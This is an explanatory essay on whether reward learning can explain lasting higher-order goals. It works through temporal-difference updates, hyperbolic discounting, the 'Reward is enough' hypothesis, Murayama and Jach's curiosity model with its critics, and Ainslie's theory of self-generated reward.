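# Whether reinforcement can produce stable higher-order goals, and the theory of self-generated reward

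## Reward, reinforcement and the puzzle of lasting goals

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by the reward that follows it. A rat that gets food after pressing a lever presses the lever more often, and a child whose joke gets a laugh tells the joke again. The psychologist Edward Thorndike stated this principle in 1911 as the "law of effect". It has become a foundation of the study of animal learning and of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error.

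Standard examples of reinforcement involve one act followed within a few seconds by one consequence. Yet people also spend forty years on a stamp collection, a faith, a branch of mathematics or chess, and many of these pursuits have no visible tie to food, comfort or money. The puzzle is how reward, which acts on the behaviour of the moment, could produce an aim that lasts for decades when most moments offer something easier to do.

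The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2017), writing in the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, lists the few outcomes that are clearly innately rewarding: food, drink, sexual stimulation, bodily comfort, sleep, relief from pain, drug effects and perhaps some kinds of exercise. Psychologists usually treat everything else as *secondary reward*, which becomes rewarding by predicting another reward. But in the laboratory, a secondary reward loses its power when it stops predicting a primary one. Ainslie argues that for most abstract modern pursuits, the chain of predictions leading back to food or comfort would be so long or improbable that little of that power could remain.

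### Three things called reward

Researchers use the word "reward" loosely. *Thorndike's Law 2.0*, an article on the brain chemical dopamine, lists several meanings, including a pleasant feeling, anything that reinforces, and anything that satisfies an appetite. For the question of lasting goals, the worst confusion is over whether "reward" means an event, a process or a number.

In everyday speech, a reward is an event or a thing, such as a slice of cake or a medal. The computer scientist Andrew Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, quotes the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's similar description of rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more".

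The cake affects what an organism does next only through some process inside the organism. Ainslie uses the word "reward" only for this internal process, which he defines as whatever makes the behaviours it follows more likely to recur. The same event can produce more or less reward. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested some of them after they had eaten, they ran more slowly at once, before they could learn that the food now rewarded them less. Reward also need not feel pleasant. Rats and human patients with electrodes in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, work vigorously to repeat the stimulation, so it rewards them by Ainslie's definition, even though the rats show no facial signs of pleasure and the patients report none.

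In reinforcement learning, reward is a number. At every time step, a component called the critic scores the current situation, and the program learns to act in ways that maximize the total score. Barto prefers to call this number a *reward signal*, because it corresponds to the output of the brain's reward system rather than to an object in the world. The usual diagram shows reward passing from an environment to an agent, but Barto warns that this agent represents only the part of an animal that learns from reward. The critic is outside that part but still inside the animal's nervous system. The mathematics doesn't specify how the reward signal arises, so a theorist who thinks that people make most of their own reward can use the same equations as one who thinks that all reward comes from outside.

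From here on, *reward* means the internal process, *a reward* means an event that sets it off, and *reward signal* means the number in a learning program. When a solver fills in the last square of a crossword, the finished grid is a reward, the process it sets off in her is reward, and the +1 a programmer might write when simulating her is the reward signal.

### How a prediction becomes rewarding

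An animal that learned only at the moment of eating would have a hard time finding out which of its earlier moves had led to the food. Reinforcement learning deals with this by having the learner estimate *value*. The value of a situation is the total reward that the learner expects from there on, with later reward counting for less. One common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

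V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the estimate for the situation the learner is leaving, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces it. V′ is the current estimate for the situation the learner has just reached, and r is the reward signal received on the way. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks V′ because the reward it stands for is still in the future. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes V. The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, which is the reward received plus the discounted reward now expected, minus the reward expected before.

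Suppose a stamp collector gives a shop's door a value of 4 and the trays inside a value of 10. When she walks in, she has received no reward yet, so r = 0. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α = 0.5, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, and the door's value rises to 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. If the trays keep their value, further visits move the door's value towards 9, where the error would be zero and learning would stop.

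The door has gained value although no reward signal arrived on that step. This gain is the formal counterpart of secondary reward. Barto explains that a rise in predicted reward acts as a reward itself, and that one secondary reward can support another earlier in the sequence. If the dealer sells his stock and the value of the trays drops to 0, the next visit produces an error of −6.5 and the door's value falls to 3.25, then to about 1.6 on the visit after that. Psychologists call this decline extinction, and Ainslie's complaint about secondary reward is based on it.

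The effect of a chain's length depends on γ. A reward of 100 fifty steps ahead has a present value of about 0.5 if γ is 0.9 per step, but about 60 if γ is 0.99. Because the theory's steps have no fixed duration, a defender of ordinary reward learning has some room to answer Ainslie by choosing a γ closer to 1 or longer steps. Extinction is harder to answer, because no choice of γ preserves the chain's value once the outcome at its end has permanently stopped.

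Recordings from dopamine neurons fit the update rule well. Theorists have equated the firing rate of these cells with the prediction error, as in the model in *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders*. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* supports this with findings that the cells fire more when a reward is better than predicted, do not respond to one that is fully predicted, and fall below their resting rate when it is worse. If a reward comes late, their firing dips when it was due and rises when it arrives. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes monkeys working through a task of several steps, in which the cells tracked the difference between the sum of the rewards ahead and the animal's prediction of that sum. It calls this the closest match to the theory reported at the time. Recordings from laboratory monkeys do not show what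 serves as r for a scholar forty years into her subject.

A prediction error of zero means only that there is nothing left to learn, not that the reward has become less rewarding. In the example, the door's value is then at its highest steady level, 9, and the collector still has good reason to keep coming. If a pursuit becomes less appealing through repetition, the cause must be a fall in r itself.

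### Why near rewards win

Delay poses a different threat. In *hyperbolic discounting*, the value of a delayed reward falls in inverse proportion to its delay. The formula, as it stands in *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination*, is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where V is now the present value of a single reward, A its size, D its delay, and k the rate at which value declines with delay. Take k = 1 per day and a choice between 60 today and 100 tomorrow. The 60 keeps its full value and the 100 shrinks to 100/2 = 50, so the smaller reward wins. Three days earlier the same two rewards lay three and four days off. They were then worth 60/4 = 15 and 100/5 = 20, and the larger one was ahead. Nothing about either reward has changed in the meantime. The person has only come closer to both.

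The rival formula, exponential discounting, is V = Ae^(−kD), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With the same k it gives no reversal:

| Days until the smaller reward | 60, hyperbolic | 100, hyperbolic | 60, exponential | 100, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 30 | 33.3 | 22.1 | 13.5 |
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 36.8 |

On the hyperbolic curve, preference switches to the smaller reward half a day before it is due, because the first day of waiting halves a reward's value while the fourth removes only a fifth of what remains. An exponential discounter, whether patient or impatient, loses the same fraction each day, so the ratio between the two rewards' values stays constant. With k = 0.3, the larger reward wins by 74 to 60 on the day the smaller one is due, and by 30 to 24 three days earlier. Exponential curves can produce a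 reversal if the smaller reward has a steeper k than the larger, but the theory then requires two rates instead of the hyperbola's one.

The temporal-difference rule discounts exponentially, since every step multiplies future reward by the same γ. A learning program with a fixed γ and accurate estimates would never plan to wait for the 100 and then take the 60. Ainslie holds that people do this, and that it is the basic condition any long-range aim has to cope with.

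The evidence that people's preferences reverse as a reward gets closer is good in places but patchy overall. Sharma and Khan (2021), in *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula*, cite an earlier experiment in which 82% of participants chose the earlier of two rewards when it was available immediately, and 37% chose it when it was 26 weeks away. In their own study of 24 people, participants chose the smaller, sooner sum in 61% of trials when it was available immediately and in 28% when the same delay was added to both sums. Other studies have found no reversal. In all these studies, participants made their choices in a single sitting. Only a few researchers have brought people back after the delay had passed, which is closer to the experience of pursuing a distant goal, and their results are mixed.

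Researchers also dispute what the hyperbolic curve measures. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value immediate payments such as $50 "shrunk" by 4% twelve times, which comes to about $30.64. Although these payments involved no delay, valuations showed the hyperbolic pattern to much the same degree as choices about real delays. People who felt sure of their choices about real delays, by contrast, discounted almost exponentially. Much of the hyperbolic pattern may therefore come from the difficulty of the arithmetic. As Enke and his co-authors point out, this criticism doesn't apply to experiments that push both payments back by the same delay, the design Sharma and Khan used. The evidence that immediate reward has a special pull is therefore stronger when it comes from preference reversals than from fitted curves.

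Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, explain preference reversals without hyperbolic discounting. In their model, people discount at a constant rate, but only as far ahead as they manage to imagine, and a month starting today takes more attention to imagine than a month starting a year from now. They cite a study in which heroin users continued a story about a man thinking over his future. The users' stories reached nine days ahead on average, while those of a comparison group reached 4.7 years. The model is new and has not been directly tested. Temptation is a problem on both accounts, but if this model is right, people can protect a distant aim by deliberately thinking further ahead, whereas the literature on hyperbolic discounting recommends binding oneself in advance.

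### What would count as a stable goal

A *higher-order goal* is an abstract aim that organises many separate choices over a long time, such as mastering a science. It differs from the 100 in the table, which is one event on one date. No single evening of study decides whether a person masters a science, and she may never be able to say that she has done it.

A goal in this sense describes a pattern in a person's choices but does not explain it. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, criticise psychologists for treating such descriptions as explanations. Hunger and similar drives do not explain why monkeys work at puzzles or why people keep learning for years, so psychologists credit them with a "need for competence". Murayama and Jach call such a need a black box, because it names a cause without showing how the cause works. They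 argue that high-level motives emerge from underlying mental computations, and that people infer the motives from regularities in their own experience and behaviour. Sheldon and Ryan (2025), in *Beyond reductionism*, reply that computation alone cannot explain what energises human behaviour and that psychology needs the higher-order motives. Ryan has a stake in the dispute, because he and Edward Deci proposed the need for competence in the 1980s. The definition above fits either position, since the pattern exists whether or not a single motive produces it.

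A goal can last a long time without being stable. A botanist who has studied mosses for thirty years may have kept at it because a university paid her. Her goal is stable if it survives temptation, repetition, and the loss of the outside reward that first supported it. She can give in to temptation for an afternoon, but not for a year. Surviving repetition, which is harder to see from outside, means that she still finds the thousandth specimen worth collecting, long after the novelty of the first has gone. The loss of outside reward is the most telling test because the update rule predicts a definite result. If the value of her work rested on salary and a teacher's praise, it should fade away after she retires and the teacher dies, as the value of the shop door did once the trays were empty. If she goes on collecting, either some other source of reward has taken over or reinforcement has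 left her with a disposition that no longer depends on its original support.

There are four competing explanations of how lasting goals arise. The simplest is that ordinary reward learning is enough, because activities far removed from outcomes such as food, approval and money can gain value by predicting them. Ainslie holds that people generate much of their reward themselves, which he calls *endogenous reward*, and that their appetite limits it. Theorists of needs reverse the explanation and argue that what an organism lacks or aims at determines what it finds rewarding. Food, for example, rewards a hungry animal by bringing its body back towards a set point. Other writers argue that reward shapes goals without becoming the goal. On this view, a botanist whose early finds brought her praise may end up caring about mosses themselves.

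## The view that ordinary reward learning is enough

The simplest explanation of a lasting goal uses only ordinary reward learning. An organism starts out finding a few things rewarding and comes to value whatever predicts them. On this view, a chess player is devoted to the game because a long chain of such predictions connects it to those original rewards, which may include a few things besides food and comfort. Animals learn from reward in any case, and if the same learning can also produce the lasting goals of scholars and collectors, psychologists have no reason to assume a separate drive for mastery.

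### How food lends value to earlier steps

Suppose a rat runs down a corridor through a white door, a grey door and a black door, and finds food worth 10 behind the black one. The black door leads straight to the food, so its value settles at 10. With γ = 0.9, the grey door settles at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the white door at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

The rat needs repeated runs to learn these values. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, value spreads back by one door per run. If α = 0.5 and every door starts at 0, the values develop like this:

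| Run | White door | Grey door | Black door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After many runs | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the second run, the grey door's value rises by 0.5 × (0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25, because the black door beyond it is already worth 5. The rule works for any number of doors. A person can learn by the same process that food depends on money, money on a job, the job on a degree, and the degree on tonight's reading.

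### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) generalised this line of thought, proposing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their main example is a squirrel that acts to keep its hunger low. It must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. A single simple reward in a complicated environment requires all of these abilities, so the squirrel needs no separate goal for memory or bluffing.

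Silver and colleagues accept that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. They go further and expect abilities to appear that nobody has rewarded individually. They also expect many different reward signals to produce much the same abilities, since a squirrel that minimised pain would also need perception and planning.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence at the time was AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi. Its reward signal was 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero found new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, without direct reward for either. An opening move in Go can come more than a hundred moves before the result, so a long chain does not by itself prevent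 secondary reward from working. But AlphaZero could play a great many games, each with a clear result, while a scholar has one career. Silver and colleagues also say that learning over very long streams of experience is impossible without feedback along the way.

The hypothesis is about abilities, so it explains less about goals than its title suggests. The squirrel becomes very good at burying nuts, but it still buries them because of hunger. A botanist who fitted this pattern would be highly skilled at pursuing food, comfort and approval, but we can't infer from the hypothesis whether she would ever come to care about mosses.

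In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) aims to state exactly which requirements a goal must meet for this proposal to hold, without confirming or refuting it. The paper separates the proposal from the one in *Reward Is Enough* (2021), which Sutton co-wrote.

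A common simplification is to use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no such reward can express certain tasks. In an invented example, an agent walks through two rooms, turning left or right in each, and its task is to turn the same way both times. Let the reward be *a* for left and *b* for right in the first room, and *c* for left and *d* for right in the second. The correct routes earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the wrong ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the two correct routes cannot both earn more than the two wrong ones.

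A vow is like this task, because what counts as keeping it depends on what the person promised earlier. The difficulty disappears if the agent remembers its first turn and the reward can depend on that memory. Since people do remember, the proof shows a limit of one mathematical simplification and does not refute reward-based theories of human goals.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to representing reward as a single number, because people and animals have conflicting objectives. It recommends a reward with several components, one for each objective. *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and rejects reward maximisation as a framework for studying intelligence. However, Spurrett (2025) points out in *Postcard from inside the black box* that all tendencies to act compete for the same limited means of acting. A botanist who cannot both do fieldwork and attend her daughter's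 wedding on the same afternoon must somehow weigh the two against each other, however many kinds of reward she has, and a single scale is the simplest way to do it.

### A model of competence without a need for competence

Murayama and Jach apply reward learning to the need for competence, the kind of motive that seems hardest to derive from rewards like food. They describe a model that explores and keeps learning even though no part of it represents such a need. They offer the model as a demonstration and do not claim it is the best available.

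The model starts with a knowledge gap. Suppose a botanist finds a moss on a slate roof, though as far as she knows the species grows only in bogs. She estimates how rewarding the explanation would be, and if the estimate is high enough, she starts looking. Finding the answer is rewarding, which raises the value she places on information of that sort. So far this is standard reinforcement, with information in place of food. But the answer also adds to her knowledge, which lets her notice gaps she couldn't have seen before. Perhaps she now knows enough to wonder why the moss is missing from the roof next door. The new gap starts the sequence again. Murayama and Jach think that most of these computations are unconscious.

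In this model, the botanist explores because information is rewarding, and her interest lasts because each answer helps her find further questions. An observer would say she has a need for competence, and she might say so too. Researchers have built related models into robots to imitate how young children explore.

Murayama and Jach draw a parallel with research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. Psychologists usually explain the findings by a motive to be consistent. In 1996 Shultz and Lepper reproduced various findings with a simulated neural network that had no such motive.

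Whether the loop keeps going depends on how many new questions each answer raises. Suppose the botanist has 10 open questions and each answer raises 0.8 new ones on average. The first 10 answers raise 8 questions, the answers to those raise 6.4 more, and she runs out after about 50 in all. With 1.1 new questions per answer, she never runs out. This could explain why people finish with a jigsaw puzzle in a week but never finish with a science. In their response to critics, Murayama and Jach cite several studies in which people became more interested in a subject as they learned more about it. These findings are consistent with the loop, but they don't show that it can continue for forty years.

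The model assumes that information is rewarding but doesn't specify which information. Candidates include novelty and various measures of uncertainty. Murayama and Jach admit that they have not fully removed motives, since their agent still has something like a motive to seek rewarding information. In his commentary on their article, Ainslie asks where that reward comes from. The model also covers only knowledge. For the need to belong, they sketch a similar loop in which pleasant contact with a group makes a person stay, which brings more contact, but they call this a thinking exercise and "not even a hypothesis".

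Stability is also an important open problem here. The computations happen from moment to moment and have no lasting strength of their own, so Murayama and Jach say it is not obvious how they could explain stable differences between people. Ratchford and Jayawickreme (2025), in *Connecting theories of personality dynamics and mental computational processes*, suggest treating a trait as the distribution of a person's momentary states. A talkative person has quiet hours, but her average hardly changes from week to week, with correlations of around 0.8. If people respond warmly when she talks, the pattern could become more fixed. Murayama and Jach like the idea but say it does not explain how circumstances and thinking interact to produce the states. The correlations are also only across weeks, so they are weak evidence that traits stay stable for decades.

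### Do motives cause anything?

The journal printed 25 commentaries with the article. Many critics accepted that psychologists should look for underlying mechanisms but objected to the conclusion that higher-order motives do not directly cause behaviour.

Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, defends the causal role of motives with a common account of causation, in which A causes B if changing A is an effective way of changing B. Making someone thirsty changes how much she drinks, and changing her need for competence changes how much she explores. By this standard, he writes, motives are "straightforwardly causal", even if a reward computation implements them. He adds that if a lower-level explanation always ruled out a higher-level one, the reward computation would lose its causal role to the neurons that implement it, and the neurons would lose theirs to subatomic particles.

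Murayama and Jach reply that experimenters can show the effect of an intervention more easily than the effect of a motive. If researchers train teachers to give pupils more choice and the pupils then do better, the training had an effect. Showing that it worked through a "need for autonomy" is much harder, because nobody has defined that need precisely enough to separate it from everything else the training changed. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it doesn't answer Scarantino's point about levels, because a motive that is hard to measure could still be a cause.

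Scarantino has a different objection to the need for competence, which is that it covers too much. Psychologists apply it both to a student trying out university subjects and to a rat exploring a maze, though the brain processes behind the two behaviours probably have little in common. If he is right, "mastering a science" may also cover several different processes, some of which reward learning explains better than others.

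In *Higher-order motivational constructs as personal-level fictions*, Jurjako (2025) thinks the dispute mixes two kinds of explanation. One concerns a person's reasons, and is complete when we understand why the action made sense to that person. The other concerns the computations and brain processes that made the action possible. "She wanted to know how the moss got onto the roof" explains why the botanist climbed a ladder, and a model of her reward system would not show that this explanation was incomplete. Jurjako also finds an inconsistency in Murayama and Jach's article. If motives emerge from computation, they are real patterns, but if people only read them into behaviour, they may not be real. He suggests treating them as useful fictions, like the equator or the average person. Murayama and Jach accept this description of their view in their response.

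They may have conceded more than they needed to. Their original article mentions that a person's beliefs about her own motives might strengthen the behaviour, as when someone enjoys studying because she thinks of herself as ambitious. The belief is then one cause of her studying, whether or not the motive exists. Such a self-description could help keep a goal stable for years.

Other critics think that motivation research already describes the mechanism. Heckhausen and Rheinberg (2025), in *Don't throw motivation out with the black box*, point to decades of research on achievement, which predicts, for instance, that people who hope for success prefer tasks of medium difficulty and that people who fear failure avoid them. Murayama and Jach compare this to knowing that a system multiplies numbers without knowing whether it uses repeated addition or partial products, which response times could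 reveal. They think most theories of motivation describe what people do with values and expectations but not how people arrive at them.

The objection in Moors (2025), *When unpacking the black box of motivation invites three forms of reductionism*, matters more for lasting goals. People often seek information for the sake of something else. Someone who wants to be popular may buy better clothes, and if that fails she may tell jokes, give up the aim, or persuade herself that she is already popular. A theory that only tracks the value of individual acts has trouble explaining how the means can change while the aim stays. Murayama and Jach respond that they see no good evidence for a general signal from a high-level motive that steers everything below it. They add that hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose subgoals as well as single actions, gives a concrete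 account of how an agent could manage goals on several levels. This reply seems adequate as an account of mechanism, since a program can learn to switch between means if several of them predict the same reward, but it doesn't explain where the reward at the top level comes from.

A last group of critics, Gernigon, Altamore and colleagues (2025), argue in *Almost, but not quite there* that the model's loop is a circular causal chain. Anyone who knows its parts can predict what it will do, so they deny that motivation "emerges" from it in the strict sense. They want to model motivation as a *dynamic system*, in which many parts influence each other at once and the whole can settle into a stable pattern that then constrains the parts. Such a system can withstand many disturbances and then change abruptly after a tiny one. People's motivation often behaves this way. For example, a botanist may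 keep working through five bad seasons and give up after one careless remark. Gernigon and colleagues say that a loop of self-reinforcing interest cannot reproduce this pattern.

Ozgan and Allen (2025), in *Motivational whack-a-mole*, worry that Murayama and Jach have replaced one large black box with several small ones, because their model cannot explain how new kinds of behaviour develop. Murayama and Jach agree that their loop is not strictly a dynamic system. They used it as an example and would welcome strictly dynamic models, though they doubt that such models will account for every motive.

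Gernigon and colleagues make a fair criticism of the loop, but not of reward learning in general. *There's no such thing as a free lunch* (Vassena and Gottlieb, 2025) describes a reward-learning model that also learns the cost of effort and adjusts how much effort to invest. When reward declines, the model first increases effort to restore performance, and its designers connect it with research on persistence and giving up. The dispute is therefore partly about which reward model is meant. None of the critics shows that reward learning cannot produce a stable goal.

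### When the prediction fails

Extinction, in which the food is permanently removed from the corridor, is a harder test. With α = 0.5, the black door's value drops from 10 to 5 on the first empty run and to 2.5 on the second. The white door's value stays at 8.1 until the third run because the loss spreads back one door at a time. An interest that is no longer rewarded should therefore weaken first at its final step and later at the earlier ones. For a while, a collector would still leave home eagerly for a fair even though her purchases there no longer pleased her.

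The same applies to career milestones. Suppose a researcher values published papers only because they have brought her promotion. If promotions stop, then at a learning rate (α) of 0.5, papers should lose half their remaining value each time she publishes another. A lower learning rate only slows the decline. At α = 0.05, the value halves after about 14 unrewarded papers, which a productive researcher could write within a few years. A mathematician who still works on proofs long after her last prize or pay rise is therefore hard to explain if proofs matter to her only as predictors of reward.

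Defenders of ordinary reward learning can first question whether the reward stopped. A retired professor may still receive letters from colleagues and admiration from her grandchildren. This reply is plausible in many cases, but it needs evidence in each one. Otherwise, defenders could use it to excuse any failed prediction.

They can also appeal to *generalisation*, the spread of learned value to similar situations. Over a lifetime, finishing difficult things has brought the mathematician approval in school, sport and marriage. A completed proof resembles those earlier achievements, so some of its value comes from kinds of achievement that are still rewarded. Generalisation slows extinction, but it cannot stop it in someone who can tell the cases apart. If proofs consistently bring no reward while other achievements still bring approval, the learning rule will eventually give proofs a separate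 value of 0.

Intermittent reward gives this view a better defence. Animals that have received food for only some of their responses usually keep responding for longer after the food stops than animals that received it every time. The simple update rule doesn't predict this. A reward of 20 on half of all occasions averages 10, and an estimate of 10 would still fall to 5 and then 2.5 once the reward stopped, just as before. The defender has to assume that the learner also judges whether the reward has stopped or is merely late. If a scholar receives recognition at random in one year out of ten, the chance of n years in a row without it is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. She could work for most of her career before the lack of recognition became strong evidence that no more was coming.

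Uncertainty about whether a reward has ended explains much persistence that looks irrational, such as that of an unsuccessful novelist. It doesn't explain persistence when the person knows that the reward has ended. A botanist whose salary stopped when she retired doesn't need years without pay to learn that it has stopped. If she valued her work only for the salary, she should lose interest faster than the learning rule implies. Experiments are needed to test whether people do.

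The strongest reply is to treat curiosity as a reward in its own right, as Murayama and Jach do with information. The botanist is then rewarded whenever she finds something out, with or without a salary. Her discoveries do not need to predict any other reward, so extinction does not affect their value as long as there is more to discover. This version of ordinary reward learning passes the test, but it does so by adding to the list of things that are rewarding from the start.

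Adding one built-in reward, such as curiosity, is easy to defend, since monkeys work at puzzles without being given food. Repeating the move is risky because, as Murayama and Jach warn, a modeller can always add a "bonus" for the behaviour to be explained without showing where that behaviour comes from. If defenders add curiosity for scientists, company for club members and something else for the devout, they will soon have as many built-in rewards as there are human pursuits. Curiosity also fits some of these pursuits badly. A believer who has said the same prayer every morning for forty years is not filling a gap in her knowledge, and neither is a collector who buys a fifth copy of a stamp.

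## The view that people generate and choose their own rewards

In *Grasping the Impalpable*, Ainslie (2013) proposes roughly that people can attach reward to almost anything. This would make it less puzzling that a believer prays every morning for forty years or that a collector wants a fifth copy of a stamp. Ainslie first presented the paper at a conference on addiction. Psychologists had begun to speak of addiction to gambling, shopping and video games, none of which puts a drug into the body. He thought they needed to explain why people want such things at all before asking why people want them too much.

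*Exogenous reward* depends on an outside event that the organism is built to find rewarding, such as food or warmth. *Endogenous reward* can be generated by a person at will, up to the limit of her appetite for it. She usually attaches it to some event, such as a win by her team, but the event need not be naturally rewarding or predict anything that is.

This claim goes further than adding curiosity to the list of built-in rewards. Ainslie points out in his 2017 article for economists that the "intrinsic" rewards robot designers give their machines are still inborn. He calls endogenous reward *assignable*, meaning that no inborn trigger determines what it attaches to. A single general capacity could then replace a separate built-in reward for each human pursuit.

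### Making reward is a behaviour

Ainslie keeps the temporal-difference update rule and adds a source for the reward signal, r. He thinks that people trigger their own reward process when they remember, daydream or imagine the future. Large areas of the human cortex are active then, and he argues that this activity must generate reward because it could not otherwise compete for attention. People often call the reward an emotion when it is conspicuous, and speak of interest or importance when it is less so.

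Ainslie defines a behaviour as anything that can replace an alternative because of its expected consequences, whether or not the person does it deliberately. Getting angry at another driver, attending to a sore toe and daydreaming about a holiday are all behaviours by this definition, and they compete for selection on a single scale. Ainslie (2014), in *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward*, agrees with theorists who think that purposes compete without a central self to coordinate them, and adds that reward determines which purposes survive.

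The idea that people generate their own rewards looks circular. If reward strengthens whatever behaviour comes before it, and generating reward is a behaviour, then generating reward should strengthen itself. A learner that could add 10 to its own reward at will would soon do nothing else. Ainslie suspects that this worry has kept theorists away from the subject.

Ainslie replies that a woman with a full refrigerator can eat whenever she likes, but she cannot get unlimited reward that way because her appetite runs out. *Appetite* here means the readiness to be rewarded, which grows with waiting and shrinks with consumption. He proposes that imagined reward also depends on appetites, such as curiosity, suspense and the wish to resolve an ambiguity. Someone who rewards herself too freely uses up the appetite and is left with very little reward, a loss he compares to inflation.

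The psychologist Raymond Dodge had a similar idea almost a century earlier, in *The Laws of Relative Fatigue* (Dodge, 1917), his presidential address to the American Psychological Association. Ainslie credits him as the first psychologist to look at how people might generate their own reward, which Dodge called "autogenic reinforcement". Dodge thought it as significant for psychology as the newly described action of adrenaline. He also saw that it is limited by what he called fatigue. People prefer new walks, new plays and new jokes, and they put off repeating a question or a phrase until the effect of the first time has worn off. Behaviourists soon banned introspection as a method, and the subject almost disappeared.

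Ainslie thinks Dodge conflated two ways a pleasure can fade. A woman who has heard ten jokes in a row wants a rest from jokes, but by the next evening her appetite for them has recovered. No amount of rest will make the first joke new to her again, though, because she has learned how it ends. Ainslie calls this permanent loss *habituation*. Dodge had also noticed that great music is an exception, because people can hear it over and over "with increasing satisfaction". Any theory of lasting goals has to explain why some pursuits are more like the music than the joke. Ainslie suggests that good art is too complex or subtle for anyone to anticipate completely.

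Appetites of this sort are hard to tell apart. Hunger and thirst are separate because a person can satisfy one and keep the other. Dodge had proposed much the same test for the mind, in which two activities share some underlying factor if tiring of one regularly brings tiredness of the other. A botanist who comes home from a day of identifying mosses bored with mosses but eager for a crossword would have at least two appetites. Ainslie admits that, apart from the main emotions, there are almost no practical ways to draw these boundaries. This is a serious gap in a theory in which appetite limits reward, because a person with a hundred separate appetites could keep rewarding herself much longer than a person with three.

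Ainslie had trouble naming the quality that makes something absorbing. "Interest" and "importance" come close, and in 2019 he added the term *hedonic importance* to distinguish it from what a person would judge to be important. A botanist may agree that her pension matters more than a moss and still find the moss far more absorbing. Educational psychologists have described how pupils' passing interest in a new topic develops into a lasting personal one, and some even say that interest functions as a reward. According to Ainslie, however, these psychologists do not ask where the motivation comes from.

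### How a pursuit becomes important

Suppose a woman goes to her first hockey match because a friend has a spare ticket. At first, she doesn't care what happens in the game. Then she decides to want the home team to win. In Ainslie's terms, she has bet a little of her motivation on an uncertain outcome. A goal by the home team is now an *occasion*, his word for an event that a person treats as the cue for taking endogenous reward. When the team scores, she feels a small thrill. At the next match, the game matters somewhat more to her, so she can stake more on it. After ten seasons, a win can be the best part of her week, but she has also committed herself to suffering when the team loses.

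An interest has to grow gradually. Ainslie imagines a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who can make the next turn of a playing card extremely important to herself, as proved by physiological measurements. He thinks nobody could collect the money, although people build up this kind of importance over months and years. A person can choose what to take an interest in without being able to choose whether the interest will grow.

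A Sudoku solver goes through the whole cycle. Her interest grows with practice, so new puzzles matter more to her than her early ones did. It wanes after several puzzles in a row and returns after a rest. Puzzles that once excited her become permanently boring, and she has to look for harder ones. Ainslie thinks the most satisfying puzzles are those whose solutions reveal further puzzles, which is close to Murayama and Jach's loop of questions and answers. But in their model information itself is rewarding, while for Ainslie the answer is an occasion for the solver to collect reward that her own interest has made available.

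He offers no equation for this growth and concedes that his account is far less precise than the models for outside rewards. His account therefore can't predict how many matches it will take to turn a visitor into a fan, or which visitors will stop after one.

Ainslie (2017), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit*, uses sport to separate the sources of reward in a single activity. A professional athlete gets reward from the physical sensations of playing, her pay, and the events of the match. A fan gets reward only from the events of the match, yet her excitement can be just as intense. This contrast is slightly exaggerated, since many fans also enjoy each other's company, which may be rewarding by nature.

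Ainslie takes an example that involves no other people from a 1968 novel by Robert Coover. Its hero, J. Henry Waugh, is a lonely accountant who runs an imaginary baseball league with dice. Nobody else knows or cares who wins. Over the years Henry's emotional life comes to depend on the league, especially on the career of one young player. Then a rare throw of the dice means that this player must die after being hit by a pitched ball. Henry feels a desperate urge to cheat, and the crisis overwhelms his life.

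Henry is fictional, so his case can show that the theory is coherent, but not that anyone is like him. Ainslie's real cases are less clear-cut. He mentions Christian saints who lived walled off from the world, and patients who withdraw to their rooms and live in fantasy. But the saints expected heaven, so a defender of ordinary reward learning could say that they were working for a very large but distant reward.

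### Pursuits and futures that predict nothing

Solitary games are Ainslie's plainest argument against the view that all reward has to come from outside. On that view, a win at solitaire can be rewarding only because it predicts some larger success in life, which in turn predicts food or comfort. But winning at solitaire doesn't predict such success, and after a few hundred games the player has had every chance to learn this. If the view were right, winning should have lost its value by then, as the shop door did once the trays were empty.

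This is a strong argument against secondary reward, but it leaves other explanations open. For example, a player with an inborn liking for resolved uncertainty would also enjoy solitaire. Ainslie's case for *assignable* reward therefore depends on the variety of things people have made central to their lives, such as baseball statistics, relics, chess endings and the Matisse on the wall. It is hard to explain all of these with a short list of inborn likings.

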